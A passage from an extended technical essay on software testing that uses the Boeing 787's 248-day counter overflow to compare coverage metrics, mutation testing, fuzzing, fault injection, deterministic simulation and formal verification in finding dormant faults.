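| Shut down the cluster over a wider range of errors than intended | 8% |
| Contained a note such as "TODO" instead of a remedy | 2% |
| Was wrong in a way that any test executing it would have shown | 23% |
| Did not allow for a complicated situation | 34% |

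The first four rows add up to 58 percent, the share that reviewers or simple tests could have caught. One "TODO" left in an error handler took down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Yuan and colleagues wrote a checker, Aspirator, that searches for the patterns in the first three rows. In nine systems it found 121 new bugs and 379 doubtful practices, with 115 false alarms, and it found five empty error handlers in its own code.

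A programmer working on HBase left an error handler empty, with the comment "Will never happen". The code it covered built a range from a timestamp to the same timestamp plus one. If the timestamp is the largest value a signed 64-bit number can hold, adding one makes it negative, so the range ends before it begins. The handler would have ignored the resulting error, and users could have lost data. A clock that counts milliseconds would take 292 million years to reach that value, but a calling program can supply any number as the timestamp.

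Of the 198 failures, 77 percent needed more than one event to trigger them, such as starting a service or writing a file, but 90 percent needed no more than three. The order of the events mattered in 88 percent of the failures that needed more than one. Three machines or fewer were enough to reproduce 98 percent of the failures.

Yuan and colleagues also found that 38 percent of the failures occurred only in systems that had been running for a long time. Testers don't always have to wait that long. For example, HBase automatically splits a table only after it grows past a threshold, but a tester can force a split on a small table. Similarly, a tester could start the 787's counter near its maximum.

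### How escaped faults differ from the rest

Yuan and colleagues had no comparison group of faults that testers caught. *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compares 7,128 faults that surfaced after release with 7,128 that developers caught before release in the same open-source C, C++ and Java projects. A program sorted the faults using clues in the bug reports, such as "steps to reproduce" in a user's report or the name of a testing tool in a developer's. The researchers checked 400 reports by hand and found 12 in the wrong group.

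The clearest difference between the escaped and caught faults was the age of the code they were in. The figures imply that a randomly chosen escaped fault is in older code than a randomly chosen caught fault about 81 percent of the time in C and C++, and about 69 percent in Java. In C and C++, escaped faults also tended to be in code that developers had changed more. The size and complexity of the code hardly differed between the two groups.

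Cotroneo and colleagues think that old code accumulates unwritten assumptions, and that a later change can break one of them without failing any test. A simpler explanation is that the faults testers catch before release are often in newly written code, while a fault that escapes ages until a user finds it. The comparison can't separate these explanations because the researchers did not record what triggered each fault or whether any test had executed the faulty code.

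Tests also trigger errors much less often than normal behavior. Hora and Fraser (2026), in *Exceptional Behaviors*, monitored the test suites of 25 Python systems as they made 17.9 million calls to 5,372 functions. They counted exceptions, which a function raises when it cannot continue normally. Of the 1,150 functions that raised at least one exception, half (576) did so in at most 10 percent of their calls. One function in Python's email library was called 9,188 times and raised an exception once, when its input was an empty string. If someone deleted the test that made this call, the suite would no longer check how the function handles an empty string.

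These percentages describe calls made by tests, so they don't show how often errors occur in real use. An exception that is rarely raised may still be adequately tested, since one good test of an empty string may be enough. In 136 functions, at least 90 percent of calls raised exceptions, because Python programmers also use exceptions for ordinary purposes such as ending a loop. The other 4,222 functions never raised an exception during the tests. Some of them never can, but any that do so in service will be doing it for the first time.

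### Planting faults on purpose

Nobody can count the undiscovered faults in a real program, so researchers often plant their own. In mutation testing, a tool makes thousands of copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus or a missing function call. The tests kill a mutant if at least one of them fails on it. Otherwise, the mutant survives. Some mutants survive because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

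In *Latent Mutants* (2025), Sohn, Soremekun and Papadakis created 131,308 mutants of 13 Java projects. For about 11 percent, tests executed the altered code but none failed. The researchers inserted mutants from this group into later versions of the same projects and had clear results for 10,383. Developers had deleted or rewritten the altered code in 48 percent of these cases, and 49 percent were still undetected after a year. In the remaining 3.5 percent, a test failed within the year, after 104 days on average.

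In 92 percent of those late detections, nobody had changed the faulty line. Either a new test or a change to other code exposed the fault, though Sohn and colleagues do not separate the two. A programmer can therefore trigger a dormant fault without touching the faulty line, as happened at NATS in 2014.

How often the tests missed a planted fault depended heavily on its type. When the tool reversed a condition, for example from "equal" to "not equal", only 5.7 percent of the mutants ran without failing a test. When it shifted a boundary, for example from "less than" to "at most", 37.4 percent did. A reversed condition gives the wrong answer for every input, but a shifted boundary does so for only one value, which tests often leave out. Some of the boundary mutants were probably harmless, so 37.4 percent overstates the share of real faults missed.

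### What coverage counts

Test coverage is the share of a program that a set of tests has executed. Line coverage measures that share in lines. Branch coverage measures it in decision outcomes, so testers must make each "if" come out both true and false. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter about decisions that combine several conditions, because testers must show that changing each condition alone can change the outcome.

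Suppose a program should shut down a generator if the voltage is high and a second sensor confirms this, or if the pilot has switched the generator off. Four tests satisfy MC/DC:

| Test | Voltage high | Sensor confirms | Pilot's switch off | Generator shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | no | no |
| 3 | yes | no | no | no |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | yes |

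Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the voltage, tests 1 and 3 only in the second sensor, and tests 3 and 4 only in the pilot's switch. Tests 1 and 2 alone would give full branch coverage, but if the programmer had forgotten the pilot's switch, both would still pass and test 4 would fail. Trying every combination would take eight tests here and 1,024 with ten conditions. MC/DC can need as few as 11 tests for ten conditions.

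Inozemtseva and Holmes note in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014) that the aviation standard DO-178B requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) for the most critical aircraft software. Its successor, DO-178C, keeps the requirement. Few teams outside aviation attempt MC/DC, though the developers of the SQLite database do.

### A clock function with full coverage

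The function below measures elapsed time on a signed 32-bit clock that counts hundredths of a second. If the clock appears to have gone backwards, the function treats the unit as broken.

```
elapsed_seconds(start, now):
    if now < start:
        enter failsafe mode
    else:
        return (now - start) / 100
```

Two tests are enough for full coverage. With a start of 1,000 and a current reading of 1,500, the function should return 5 seconds. With a start of 1,500 and a current reading of 1,000, it should enter failsafe mode. Together they execute every line and take both branches. They also satisfy MC/DC, since the decision has only one condition.

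If the clock runs for 248 days, a measurement can start at 2,147,483,600, 47 ticks below the maximum. One second later, the clock has overflowed and reads −2,147,483,596. This is less than the starting value, so the unit enters failsafe mode although nothing is wrong with it. The 787's fault may have worked like this.

A coverage report would not reveal the problem, because coverage measures which code the tests execute, not which values that code handles. On day 248 the unit executes the same line as in the second test, and the line does what the test checked. The fault appears only with certain clock readings, and the tests tried only two of the 2^64 (about 18 billion billion) possible pairs. AI agents have also found a fault in the video software FFmpeg on a line that tests had executed very often.

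Mutation testing would not have helped much either. Testers could add a third test with two equal readings, which would kill the mutant that changes "less than" to "at most". The three tests would also kill mutants that reverse the condition or change the arithmetic. All three tests can use readings far below the maximum.

The function would be correct without its safety check. On ordinary hardware the subtraction overflows too, and the two overflows cancel, leaving 100 ticks, or one second. A programmer who tested only the arithmetic at the boundary would conclude that the clock could overflow safely.

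### The dispute over coverage and fault detection

High coverage might still indicate that a test suite is good at finding faults in general. Inozemtseva and Holmes examined this in five large Java programs. They drew 31,000 suites at random from the developers' tests, in fixed sizes from 3 to 3,000 tests, and measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it killed.

Suites with higher coverage killed more mutants. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well one ranking predicts another, was between 0.79 and 0.95. But larger suites cover more code and kill more mutants, so size alone might explain the correlation. When the researchers compared suites of the same size, the correlation fell in every program. For Joda Time, a date-handling library, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between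 0.46 and 0.85.

How far the correlation fell depended partly on the scoring. The Apache POI figures use the share of all mutants that a suite killed. Inozemtseva and Holmes also calculated the share killed among mutants on lines the suite had executed, and the correlations at a fixed suite size were then generally low. But this second score leaves out the most obvious benefit of higher coverage, that the tests reach more code.

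Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than line coverage did. Inozemtseva and Holmes therefore suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement might raise costs without necessarily improving quality. But they measured only a similar criterion, not MC/DC itself, and none of their programs was avionics software.

By contrast, a study of 250 Java projects by other researchers, also from 2014, found a strong correlation between coverage and fault detection, and accounting for suite size did not improve its predictions. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues tried to resolve such contradictions in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Holmes was a co-author, so he was criticising a method he had used himself.

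Chen and colleagues argue that researchers should not hold test suite size fixed when measuring the effect of coverage. Developers write tests to exercise a new feature, expose a bug or reach code that no test has executed, rather than picking a set number at random. Size and coverage also rise together, so holding one fixed removes much of the variation in the other. If they were perfectly correlated, suites of the same size would all have the same coverage, and nobody could measure its effect even if coverage determined how many faults a suite found.

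They also point out a ceiling on some of these correlations. Several researchers had recorded only whether a suite detected one particular fault. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation between such a yes-or-no result and a normally distributed score can't exceed about 0.8. If 90 percent of the suites detect the fault, it can't exceed 0.58. One fault in the Closure compiler shows how easily this happens. Of 6,068 available tests, 23 expose the fault, so a random tenth of the tests will include at least one of them with a probability of about:

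1 − 0.9^23 = 0.91

The highest possible correlation is then 0.56, so a result that looks moderate may be close to the maximum. This objection applies mainly to a 2018 study of real faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes scored each suite on thousands of mutants and used a different correlation measure, so this limit doesn't explain their result.

The objection about size is valid and does apply to them. A low correlation among suites of equal size shows neither that coverage is useless nor that it is a good predictor. A developer who writes tests for unexecuted code increases both the suite's size and its coverage, and can expect to find more faults without knowing which increase is responsible.

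Neither paper can show how well coverage predicts the detection of dormant faults like the 787's. Inozemtseva and Holmes had to exclude harmless mutants, such as one in which a loop that counts up by ones stops at "10 or more" instead of at exactly 10. They couldn't inspect every mutant that a program's complete test suite missed, so they assumed that all of these were harmless. This removed 35 percent of all mutants in Apache POI. At least one test in the pool exposed each real fault that Chen and colleagues analysed. Both sets of data therefore left out faults that no existing test could trigger.

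### Combinations of settings

In a program with 30 on/off settings, tests can reach full coverage after trying very few of the possible combinations. In combinatorial testing, testers choose those few so that every combination of any two settings, or any three, appears in at least one test. With three settings, four tests include every pair: all off, only the first two on, only the first and third on, and only the last two on. With 30 settings, eight tests are enough to include every pair.

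This works only if most failures depend on a few settings at once. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports from several kinds of software, including medical devices and a web browser. Most failures depended on one or two particular values, and none needed more than six. Yuan and colleagues similarly found that 90 percent of failures needed at most three events, though they counted events in a sequence rather than settings.

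Even testing every combination of six switch settings is manageable. Thirty on/off switches have about 38 million such combinations, and a random test has a 1 in 64 chance of including any particular one. After 1,109 random tests, the expected number still missing is below one, so some set of 1,109 tests must include them all.

NATS's 2014 failure depended on two conditions, the number of roles and the display mode. According to NATS, the 2023 failure needed six attributes in one flight plan, which is at the top of NIST's range. But testers can combine only the values they have listed. NATS's testers could have combined their usual 146 roles with every mode without finding the 2014 fault. The 787's failure depended only on the time since power-up, so a test that included a value above 248 days would have found it.

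Combinatorial tests of settings can also miss failures that depend on the order of events, as Amazon's DynamoDB outage did.

### Lines that no test has executed

A gap in coverage is stronger evidence than a high score, because a test can't check what a line does without executing it. The complete test suite of HSQLDB, a database in the study by Inozemtseva and Holmes, executes 27 percent of the program's statements, so the developers' tests provide no direct evidence about the other 73 percent. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find such untested code rather than as a target.

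This is particularly useful for error handling. Yuan and colleagues suggest starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that reaches it. The usual method is to run the whole system, inject errors and hope some reach the faulty handler. Hadoop's developers already had a tool for injecting errors, and the failures in the survey were probably ones it had missed. A list of unexecuted handlers would have pointed to the faults in the fourth row of the table above, which any test that ran the handler would have exposed.

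Operators can also count which lines of code run during a staged rollout. When Google introduced its quota check in 2025, this measurement would have shown engineers that the code that later crashed had never run, so the lack of failures during the rollout was no evidence about that code. The same measurement would probably not have drawn attention to the 787's counter, because the code that advanced it ran from the moment the power came on.

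## Fuzzing, fault injection and simulated time

A coverage report can show testers which code has never run, but they still have to find an input or event that runs it. Fuzzing automates the search for inputs. Some conditions, such as a failed memory request or eight months of running time, don't come from an input, so testers have to create them artificially.

### The fuzzing loop

Most programs reject random data within their first few instructions, so blind guessing tests very little. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep any input that gets further than earlier ones and build on it. Michal Zalewski made the method practical in 2014 with a fuzzer called American Fuzzy Lop (AFL). Its successor works in much the same way, as AFL++'s *Afl Fuzz Approach* describes:

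1. The tester supplies a few valid inputs, which form a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and shortens it as far as it can without changing how the program behaves.
3. It makes many altered copies by flipping bits, adding small numbers, deleting or repeating blocks, and inserting values such as 0, 1 and the largest integer.
4. It runs the program on each copy and records the branches taken.
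5. If a copy takes a new branch, it joins the queue. The fuzzer saves copies that crash or hang the program separately and discards most of the rest.
6. The fuzzer returns to step 2.

Suppose a program checks for a four-letter code at the start of a file, one letter at a time. A blind fuzzer has about a 1 in 4.3 billion (256^4) chance of guessing all four bytes. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first input with the correct first letter, because that input takes a new branch, and then has only three letters to find. If it always alters the right byte, it needs about 256 tries per letter, or roughly 1,000 in all.

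Zalewski's original design document, AFL++'s *Technical Details*, reports a test on GNU patch, a program that applies edits to text files. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of the program's code. AFL reached 1,765 in a comparable number of runs, and it assembled an edit file with four sections without a description of the format.

### Why fuzzers miss states that build up slowly

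Unlike each correct letter, each tick of a clock leads to the same branch as the one before. AFL does record roughly how often a branch runs, in eight bands, the highest of which is "128 or more". An input that raises the number of passes through a loop from 100 to 200 therefore counts as new, but one that raises it from 200 to 2 billion does not. AFL's branch counters have only eight bits and sometimes wrap around to zero, which Zalewski accepted to keep AFL fast.

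AFL also stops any run that exceeds a time limit. The default limit is five times the program's normal running time, rounded up to the next multiple of 20 milliseconds, so a program that usually takes 3 milliseconds gets 20. Even counting one tick every nanosecond, that program would need 2.1 seconds to reach 2^31, more than 100 times the limit. Each run normally starts from a fresh copy of the program, so nothing carries over between inputs. AFL++ can reuse one running copy for many inputs, but its documentation describes leftover state as a sign of incomplete clean-up.

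*Following Dragons* (2026) notes that many real bugs depend on stored state that produces no new coverage once a fuzzer has explored the surrounding code. In a program that moves a player through a maze, for example, a fuzzer soon runs the code for all four directions and for hitting a wall. After that, coverage is the same whether the player is at the start or one step from the goal. The tool IJON lets a developer add a line of code that reports the player's coordinates, so each new position counts as progress.

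*AIJon* (Vadayath, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write such annotations and tested them on Magma, a collection of known bugs in real programs. With the annotations, the fuzzer found 16 bugs faster than plain AFL++ did and 18 more slowly. Annotations by human experts did about as well. One reason for the mixed result is that annotations make the fuzzer concentrate on particular parts of the program and stay there. It reached the code containing one bug 4 million times before triggering the bug. It kept returning after that, when there was nothing more to find there, and had reached the code almost 64 million times by the end of the 24-hour run.

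An annotation that rewarded higher counter values wouldn't have solved the 787 problem, because the fuzzer would still have had to raise the counter towards 2^31 within its time limit.

### Fuzzers that keep track of state

Network servers are a less extreme case. A file server may accept commands only after a user name and a password, so a fuzzer has to send several messages in the right order. AFLNet, released in 2020, sends such sequences and uses the server's reply codes to track its state. In *AFLNet Five Years Later*, AFLNet's creators, Meng, Pham and colleagues (2024), ran it with and without this feedback on 12 servers, ten times each for 24 hours. With the feedback, AFLNet found about 36 times more state transitions on average, though two servers account for nearly all of that average. The median gain was about 80 percent, and code coverage rose by 0.01 percent.

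One possible explanation, which Meng and colleagues themselves suggest, is that reply codes define state poorly for some servers. Other fuzzers use hashes of memory contents or the values of particular variables, and *APFuzz* (2026) reports that these fuzzers build different models of the same server. Large gains in state coverage are therefore hard to compare. The fuzzer in *Stateful Greybox Fuzzing* (2022) covered 33 times more sequences of state transitions than LibFuzzer, a standard tool, but it was designed to seek out such sequences.

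A more informative comparison counts crashes as well. Siroš, Singelée and Preneel (2026), in *InterceptFuzz*, gave three fuzzers the same means of delivering packets, so that they differed mainly in how they handled state. Concat simply joins the messages into one file and gives it to AFL++. InterceptFuzz stores sequences of packets that led somewhere new, replays one of them exactly, and then alters the next packet. Two of the targets were OpenThread, which runs wireless networks of small devices, and a simulated Wi-Fi network:

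| Fuzzer | OpenThread: extra branches | OpenThread: distinct crashes | Wi-Fi: extra branches | Wi-Fi: distinct crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFLNet | 1,689 | 0 | 233 | 21 |
| Concat | 3,969 | 7 | 755 | 17 |
| InterceptFuzz | 4,281 | 7 | 867 | 20 |

The extra branches are medians over ten runs and exclude those that normal traffic already covers. The crashes are totals over all ten runs.

Concat covered more code than AFLNet on both targets, even though it handles state crudely. On Wi-Fi, AFLNet found the most distinct crashes with the least coverage, probably because most of the crashes occur during packet decoding, which the program does for every packet it receives. The replay method was most useful for reaching deep states. A normal exchange in the OpenThread test had four packets, while the deepest state InterceptFuzz kept was typically 46 packets in.

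That is still far from two billion ticks, and faster or better-designed fuzzers may not close the gap soon. *A Systematic Review of Integration and Reproducibility of Fuzzing Research into AFL++* (2026) measured AFL++'s progress over the years in 645,000 CPU-hours of experiments and found that coverage gains had largely stalled.

### Empty and full stores

Testers don't need a fuzzer to reach the limits of a list, table or queue. If it can hold N entries, a short series of tests covers the states where programmers most often make mistakes:

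| Test | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|
| 0 entries | The program reads the latest entry when there is none |
| 1 entry | Removing the only entry leaves a reference to it behind |
| N − 1 entries, then add one | The program refuses an entry that should fit |
| N entries | The program assumes there is always a free place |
| N + 1 entries | The program crashes or writes past the end instead of refusing |
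| An entry with a missing field | The program uses the field without checking for it |
| An entry of zero length | The program looks for a first character |
| Filling and emptying many times | The program loses a little space each time |

Cloudflare could have found the bug behind its November 2025 crash by testing with two files, one with 200 features and one with 201. Google could have found the bug in its quota check by testing with one policy that had blank fields.

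Repeated filling and emptying also tests circular queues, which return to the first slot after writing to the last. Filling a 1,000-slot queue once and then emptying it never triggers that return. The tester has to remove some entries and then add more.

When a program has room for millions of entries, testers can build a version with room for only four and run every case in seconds. But at least one test has to use the real maximum. The small version would not have found the NATS fault of 2014, because a four-entry table would never have reached the mistaken limit of 151.

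### How SQLite's developers make things fail

SQLite is a small database that is built into other programs. *How SQLite Is Tested* (2026) reports that the library has about 156,000 lines of code and 590 times as much test code. Much of the test code checks what happens when something goes wrong.

Programs ask the operating system for memory constantly, and on a server the request almost never fails. On small devices it often does. The developers therefore replace the function that supplies memory with one they can rig to fail:

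1. They make the first memory request fail, run a database operation, and check that SQLite handles the error correctly.
2. They make the second request fail instead and run the same operation again, then the third, and so on.
3. They stop when the operation finishes without reaching the rigged failure.
4. They repeat the whole series, but now every request after the first failure fails too.

An operation that makes 500 memory requests needs 501 runs for each series, or 1,002 in all. The method runs the error handling for every request without testers having to know where that code is. Failing every pair of requests would take another 124,750 runs, so testers have to choose which combinations to try. SQLite's developers test some that are likely to matter, such as running out of memory while recovering from a crash.

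They test disk errors with the same kind of loop and then check the database for corruption. For power failures, they save a copy of the simulated disk after a set number of disk operations, damage it in ways typical of a power loss, and reopen the database. The interrupted change must be either complete or entirely absent. They then repeat the test with the failure one operation later.

SQLite also has fixed limits, such as the maximum number of columns in a table, and its tests go up to each limit and past it. The code contains 1,184 markers that verify this. If a line checks whether a is greater than b, the developers can require one test in which a equals b and another in which a equals b + 1. These values lie on either side of the boundary, so the two tests together expose the shifted boundaries that survived so often in the mutation experiment by Sohn and colleagues.

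### What fuzzers found after full coverage

SQLite's tests reach full branch coverage and full MC/DC for its core code. Fuzzers still found many problems when AFL appeared in 2014. Most were internal checks that failed in obscure circumstances, but a fair number were crashes and a few were wrong answers.

Later the developers wrote their own fuzzer, which alters both the database file and the query. It found faults that fuzzers altering only one of them had missed. It runs continuously on sixteen processor cores, each testing about 400 cases a second, for a total of about 550 million a day. Since then, reports from outside fuzzers have almost stopped. This is good evidence about malformed files and queries, but not about conditions that neither kind of fuzzer creates.

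SQLite's developers see a tension between full test coverage and resistance to fuzzing. Careful programmers add checks for conditions that should never occur. If they are right, no test can trigger these checks, so the checks lower coverage, and a team that wants 100 percent has a reason to delete them. But without them, a fuzzer is more likely to find a harmful code path.

As a compromise, SQLite's developers mark the conditions they believe are always true or always false. Coverage measurements leave out the marked conditions, and most test runs stop with an error if one turns out differently than expected. The released program keeps the checks. Leaving them out of coverage removes the reason to delete them, but the code behind them has never run in a passing test and would run for the first time if one of the developers' expectations failed in service.

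Full test coverage still helped after fuzzing became routine. The developers found that it let them quickly fix the bugs that fuzzers reported, with little risk of breaking something else. They don't think full coverage is worth the effort for a typical application. Most of their computing time now goes to fuzzing.

### Three ways to reach day 248

Neither fuzzing nor rigged memory requests would advance the 787's counter by eight months. Testers could wait, speed up the clock, or start the counter close to its limit:

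| Method | Time to pass 2^31 | Time to pass 2^63 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, at 100 ticks a second | 248.55 days | 2.9 billion years |
| Simulate 1 million ticks a second | 36 minutes | 292,000 years |
| Start 5 minutes below the limit | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

Waiting tests the real equipment and works even if the testers don't know about the counter, but few test schedules allow enough time for it. A simulated clock also works without that knowledge, provided that all the software takes its time from that clock. It can also reveal other effects of long running, such as memory that slowly fills up. Starting the counter near its limit is by far the fastest method and the only practical one for a 64-bit counter, but the testers have to know that the counter exists.

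Linux has used the third method for more than twenty years. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, counts ticks in a variable called jiffies. In February 2003, a developer who signed the message Tim posted a change that makes the lower 32 bits of this counter wrap around five minutes after the machine starts. At 1,000 ticks a second, the starting value is:

2^32 − (300 × 1,000) = 4,294,667,296

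Another developer had argued that this must not be optional, so that people who write drivers (the programs that control hardware) would run into their own bugs and fix them. Tim made it unconditional. Users notice nothing if the software handles the wraparound correctly. Con Kolivas (2005) explained to a puzzled user that the test happens after 5 minutes instead of 50 days.

Andrew Morton (2003) soon reported that the change had exposed a bug in qlogicfc, a storage driver, that would have made 64-bit machines fail after 49 days. Code that used only 32 bits of the 64-bit counter was near its limit, even though the full counter was not. When someone proposed making the full counter wrap early too, Andi Kleen (2003) calculated that it would take about 584 million years to wrap and called the idea "somewhat pointless".

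If Boeing had started the 787's counter in this way, the first laboratory test to last longer than five minutes would probably have revealed the fault. The change would also have helped in service, because a signed 32-bit counter that has wrapped to its lowest value takes 497 days to reach its maximum again, twice as long as from zero. But an overflow fault that testers missed would occur soon after every power-up, on every aircraft. That is probably acceptable for a desktop computer, and might be for an aircraft at the gate, but engineers would have to be sure that the five minutes always ended before take-off.

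The early wrap tests only one counter, and only the software running when it wraps. It does not test a counter inside a device's firmware, such as the one in the B200 processors.

### Simulating a whole cluster

Databases that run on many machines fail in ways that are hard to reproduce, because messages arrive in a slightly different order each time. To deal with this, the makers of FoundationDB, one such database, wrote a simulator along with the product. It runs an entire cluster in a single thread, with a simulated clock, network and set of disks. The same starting conditions always produce the same run, so engineers can replay a failed simulation as often as they like. *Correct and robust, choose both* quotes the team as saying that FoundationDB existed only in simulation for its first 18 months.

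FoundationDB's *Simulation and Testing* reports tens of thousands of simulations every night, with machines that shut down and come back, disks that fill up, and networks that slow down or stop. Engineers competed informally to invent the most revealing failure. The winner, "swizzle-clogging", cuts the network connections of a random group of machines one by one over a few seconds, then restores them one by one in a different random order. Delaying parts of a simulated system in this way could have exposed Amazon's DynamoDB fault, which appeared only after an unusual delay.

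FoundationDB's makers estimate that they have run the equivalent of about a trillion CPU-hours of simulation, or 114 million years. That is far more than the 342,000 years of testing that a target of one failure per billion hours requires, but the estimate includes an allowance for how much harsher the simulated failures are than real ones. It also combines a very large number of separate runs, so it doesn't show that any simulated machine stayed on for 248 days. Simulated time usually passes about ten times as fast as real time, so a single 248-day run would take about 25 days.

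TigerBeetle, a database for financial transactions, has a similar simulator. TigerBeetle's *Protocol-Aware Deterministic Simulation Testing* (2026) says the simulator takes minutes to explore scenarios that would take months to occur in production. TigerBeetle's engineers also use it to check what happens inside each machine, not only the answers users receive. In a cluster of three, two working machines are enough to answer every request, so users would not notice if the third were stuck. The cluster would then stop as soon as one more machine failed. The simulator looks for this dormant failure by checking that each machine has repaired any missing data for which an intact copy exists elsewhere.

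### Missed failures, false alarms and missing parts

A fuzzer needs an oracle, a way to decide whether a run went wrong, and most check for crashes. That check would miss the bug in the previous section's elapsed-time function. If a fuzzer supplied both clock readings, it would soon try the largest signed integer as the first. The function would then enter failsafe mode, as it does whenever the second reading is lower than the first, so the fuzzer would record neither a crash nor a new branch. To catch the bug, testers would have to add a rule, for example that a unit must never enter failsafe mode when the true elapsed time is one second.

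To check for wrong answers, SQLite's developers run 7.2 million queries on SQLite and four other databases and compare the results. They also run tests with SQLite's optimizations on and then off, since these should never change a result. Manuel Rigger, a researcher who builds fuzzers that look for wrong answers, has still found many in SQLite, mostly in obscure conversions between data types.

Testers who create a state artificially can produce failures that would never happen in service. If someone set the 787's counter to day 248 but left an earlier clock reading at zero, the software would calculate a gap of eight months and might shut down for that reason alone. Linux avoids this by setting its counter before any other code has read it. Siroš and colleagues face the same problem because their fuzzers alter packets in both directions, and an attacker couldn't control the packets sent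 by the device under attack. They recommend fixing such crashes anyway, since a later change to the code may make them reachable.

That seems right when the fix takes little work. But insisting on realistic states led NATS's testers to miss the 2014 fault.

A simulator can also leave out the part that fails. Siroš and colleagues' third target was a simulated mobile phone network that implements only a small part of the real protocol. All three fuzzers ended with similar coverage there, probably because they had reached most of the code. The makers of FoundationDB and TigerBeetle know that simulators have such gaps, so they also test outside them. FoundationDB is tested with real hardware failures, and TigerBeetle through the interface that customers use. SQLite's developers rerun their tests on the program as delivered, without the code added to measure coverage, and have found bugs in three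 compilers. Another method is to cause failures deliberately in live services.

A simulator would have exposed the 787 fault only if it ran the actual generator software, including its counter. If it had modeled each control unit only as working or failed, engineers could have simulated centuries of flight without seeing the power loss on day 248.

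## What formal checks can establish about states never visited

A fuzzer or simulator has to bring a program into a state to show what happens there, but a proof can cover states the program has never reached. For example, we know that n × (n + 1) is even for every whole number n without trying each one, because one of two neighbouring whole numbers is always even. Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to programs. An engineer writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do, and a tool checks an argument that the program meets it.

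A proof about unvisited states usually depends on an invariant, a statement about the system's state that is true at the start and that every step preserves. Any reachable state is a finite number of steps from the start, so the invariant holds there too, even if no copy of the system has ever been in that state.

### The 248-day counter, checked three ways

Suppose the 787's counter is a signed 32-bit number that starts at zero and goes up by one every hundredth of a second. The property to check is that it never becomes negative.

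In bounded checking, a tool writes out the program's first k steps as one long formula, and a solver searches for values that would break the property. Unlike a test, this covers every possible input during those steps. Any failure it finds can happen in the program as described, because the sequence begins at the program's actual initial state. But a check of 1,000 steps covers only the first ten seconds after power-up. To reach the counter's overflow on step 2^31, the formula would need more than two billion copies of the step.

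Induction splits the problem into two questions:

1. Does the property hold at the start? The counter is at zero, so it does.
2. If the property holds in some state, does it still hold one step later? The solver may choose any count that isn't negative. It chooses 2,147,483,647, and adding one gives −2,147,483,648, so the answer is no.

This takes a fraction of a second, because the solver doesn't have to count up to the number it chooses. The drawback is that it may also choose a number the program can never reach. Suppose the programmers had made the counter start again after 120 days, which is 1,036,800,000 ticks:

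```
if counter == 1,036,800,000:
    counter = 0
else:
    counter = counter + 1
```

This counter can't overflow, but induction still fails for the same reason. The count 2,147,483,647 isn't negative and isn't equal to the limit, so the program would add one to it. To remove the false alarm, the engineer has to strengthen the invariant to "the counter is between 0 and 1,036,800,000". Every count in that range leads to another count in the range, so the proof holds for any running time.

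Interval analysis records only the smallest and largest values each variable might have. For a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each round, the range is 0 to 0 at first, then 0 to 1, then 0 to 2. The tool then raises the upper end straight to the maximum, 2,147,483,647, so that it doesn't have to continue for two billion rounds. This shortcut is called widening. Adding one to a number in the widened range can give 2,147,483,648, which doesn't fit in the variable, so the tool flags the addition.

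| Method | Original counter | Counter that restarts after 120 days | 64-bit counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded checking, 1,000 steps | Finds nothing | Finds nothing | Finds nothing |
| Induction | Finds the overflow | False alarm until the invariant is stronger | Finds an overflow 2.9 billion years away |
| Interval analysis | Flags the addition | False alarm | Flags the addition |

Both false alarms in the middle column disappear if the programmer tests whether the count is "at least" the limit instead of "equal to" it, since the addition then runs only on counts below the limit. This also makes the program safer, because if a memory error ever pushed the count past the limit, the "equal to" version would keep adding until the count overflowed.

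Unlike Linux's early wraparound, induction and interval analysis work even if nobody knows the counter exists. Either could have found the 787's fault before the first flight if engineers had applied it to the generator software and taken the warning seriously. An engineer might reasonably have dismissed the warning, reasoning that no airliner stays powered for eight months. But completing the proof would have required writing that assumption down, and airlines can follow a written assumption. The FAA's order to switch the power off every 120 days was effectively a written assumption of this kind.

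### A fault 35 steps from the start

Searching outward from the starting point works much better when a fault is a few dozen steps away, hidden among many possible orders of events. Engineers at Amazon Web Services described such a case in 2015. They had modelled how DynamoDB, the database at the centre of the October 2025 outage, keeps copies of data on several machines. They wrote the model in TLA+, a mathematical language for describing designs, and ran a model checker, a tool that explores the states a model can reach. They found that DynamoDB could lose data if failures and recoveries happened in a particular order among other operations. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed the fault.

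With only two possible events at each step, there would be 2^35, or about 34 billion, sequences of 35 steps. A model checker can cover them all because many sequences lead to the same state, and it needs to explore each state only once.

The sequence behind the 2025 outage was much shorter. A model with two DNS Enactors and a clean-up job, in which any of them could pause for any length of time, would have included that sequence. But someone would have had to choose to model that part of the system, which probably looked less risky than the database itself.

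A TLA+ model describes a design, not the code, and its whole numbers have no maximum. If engineers had modelled the 787's generator control with such numbers, the model would have passed every check, but the real counter would still overflow after 248 days. A modeller who thought of this could give the counter a maximum of 4, and the checker would reach the overflow within a few steps.

### A correct proof about the wrong numbers

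The same gap between ideal and real numbers invalidated a well-known proof. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. In his 1986 book *Programming Pearls*, Jon Bentley proved a version of it correct and then tested it. Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch's own version, in Java's standard library, had the same bug for about nine years before the bug broke someone's program.

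The program finds the middle by adding the lowest and highest positions still in play and dividing by two. Take a list of 1.5 billion items in which the one sought is near the end. After one round, the lowest position is 750,000,000 and the highest is 1,499,999,999:

750,000,000 + 1,499,999,999 = 2,249,999,999

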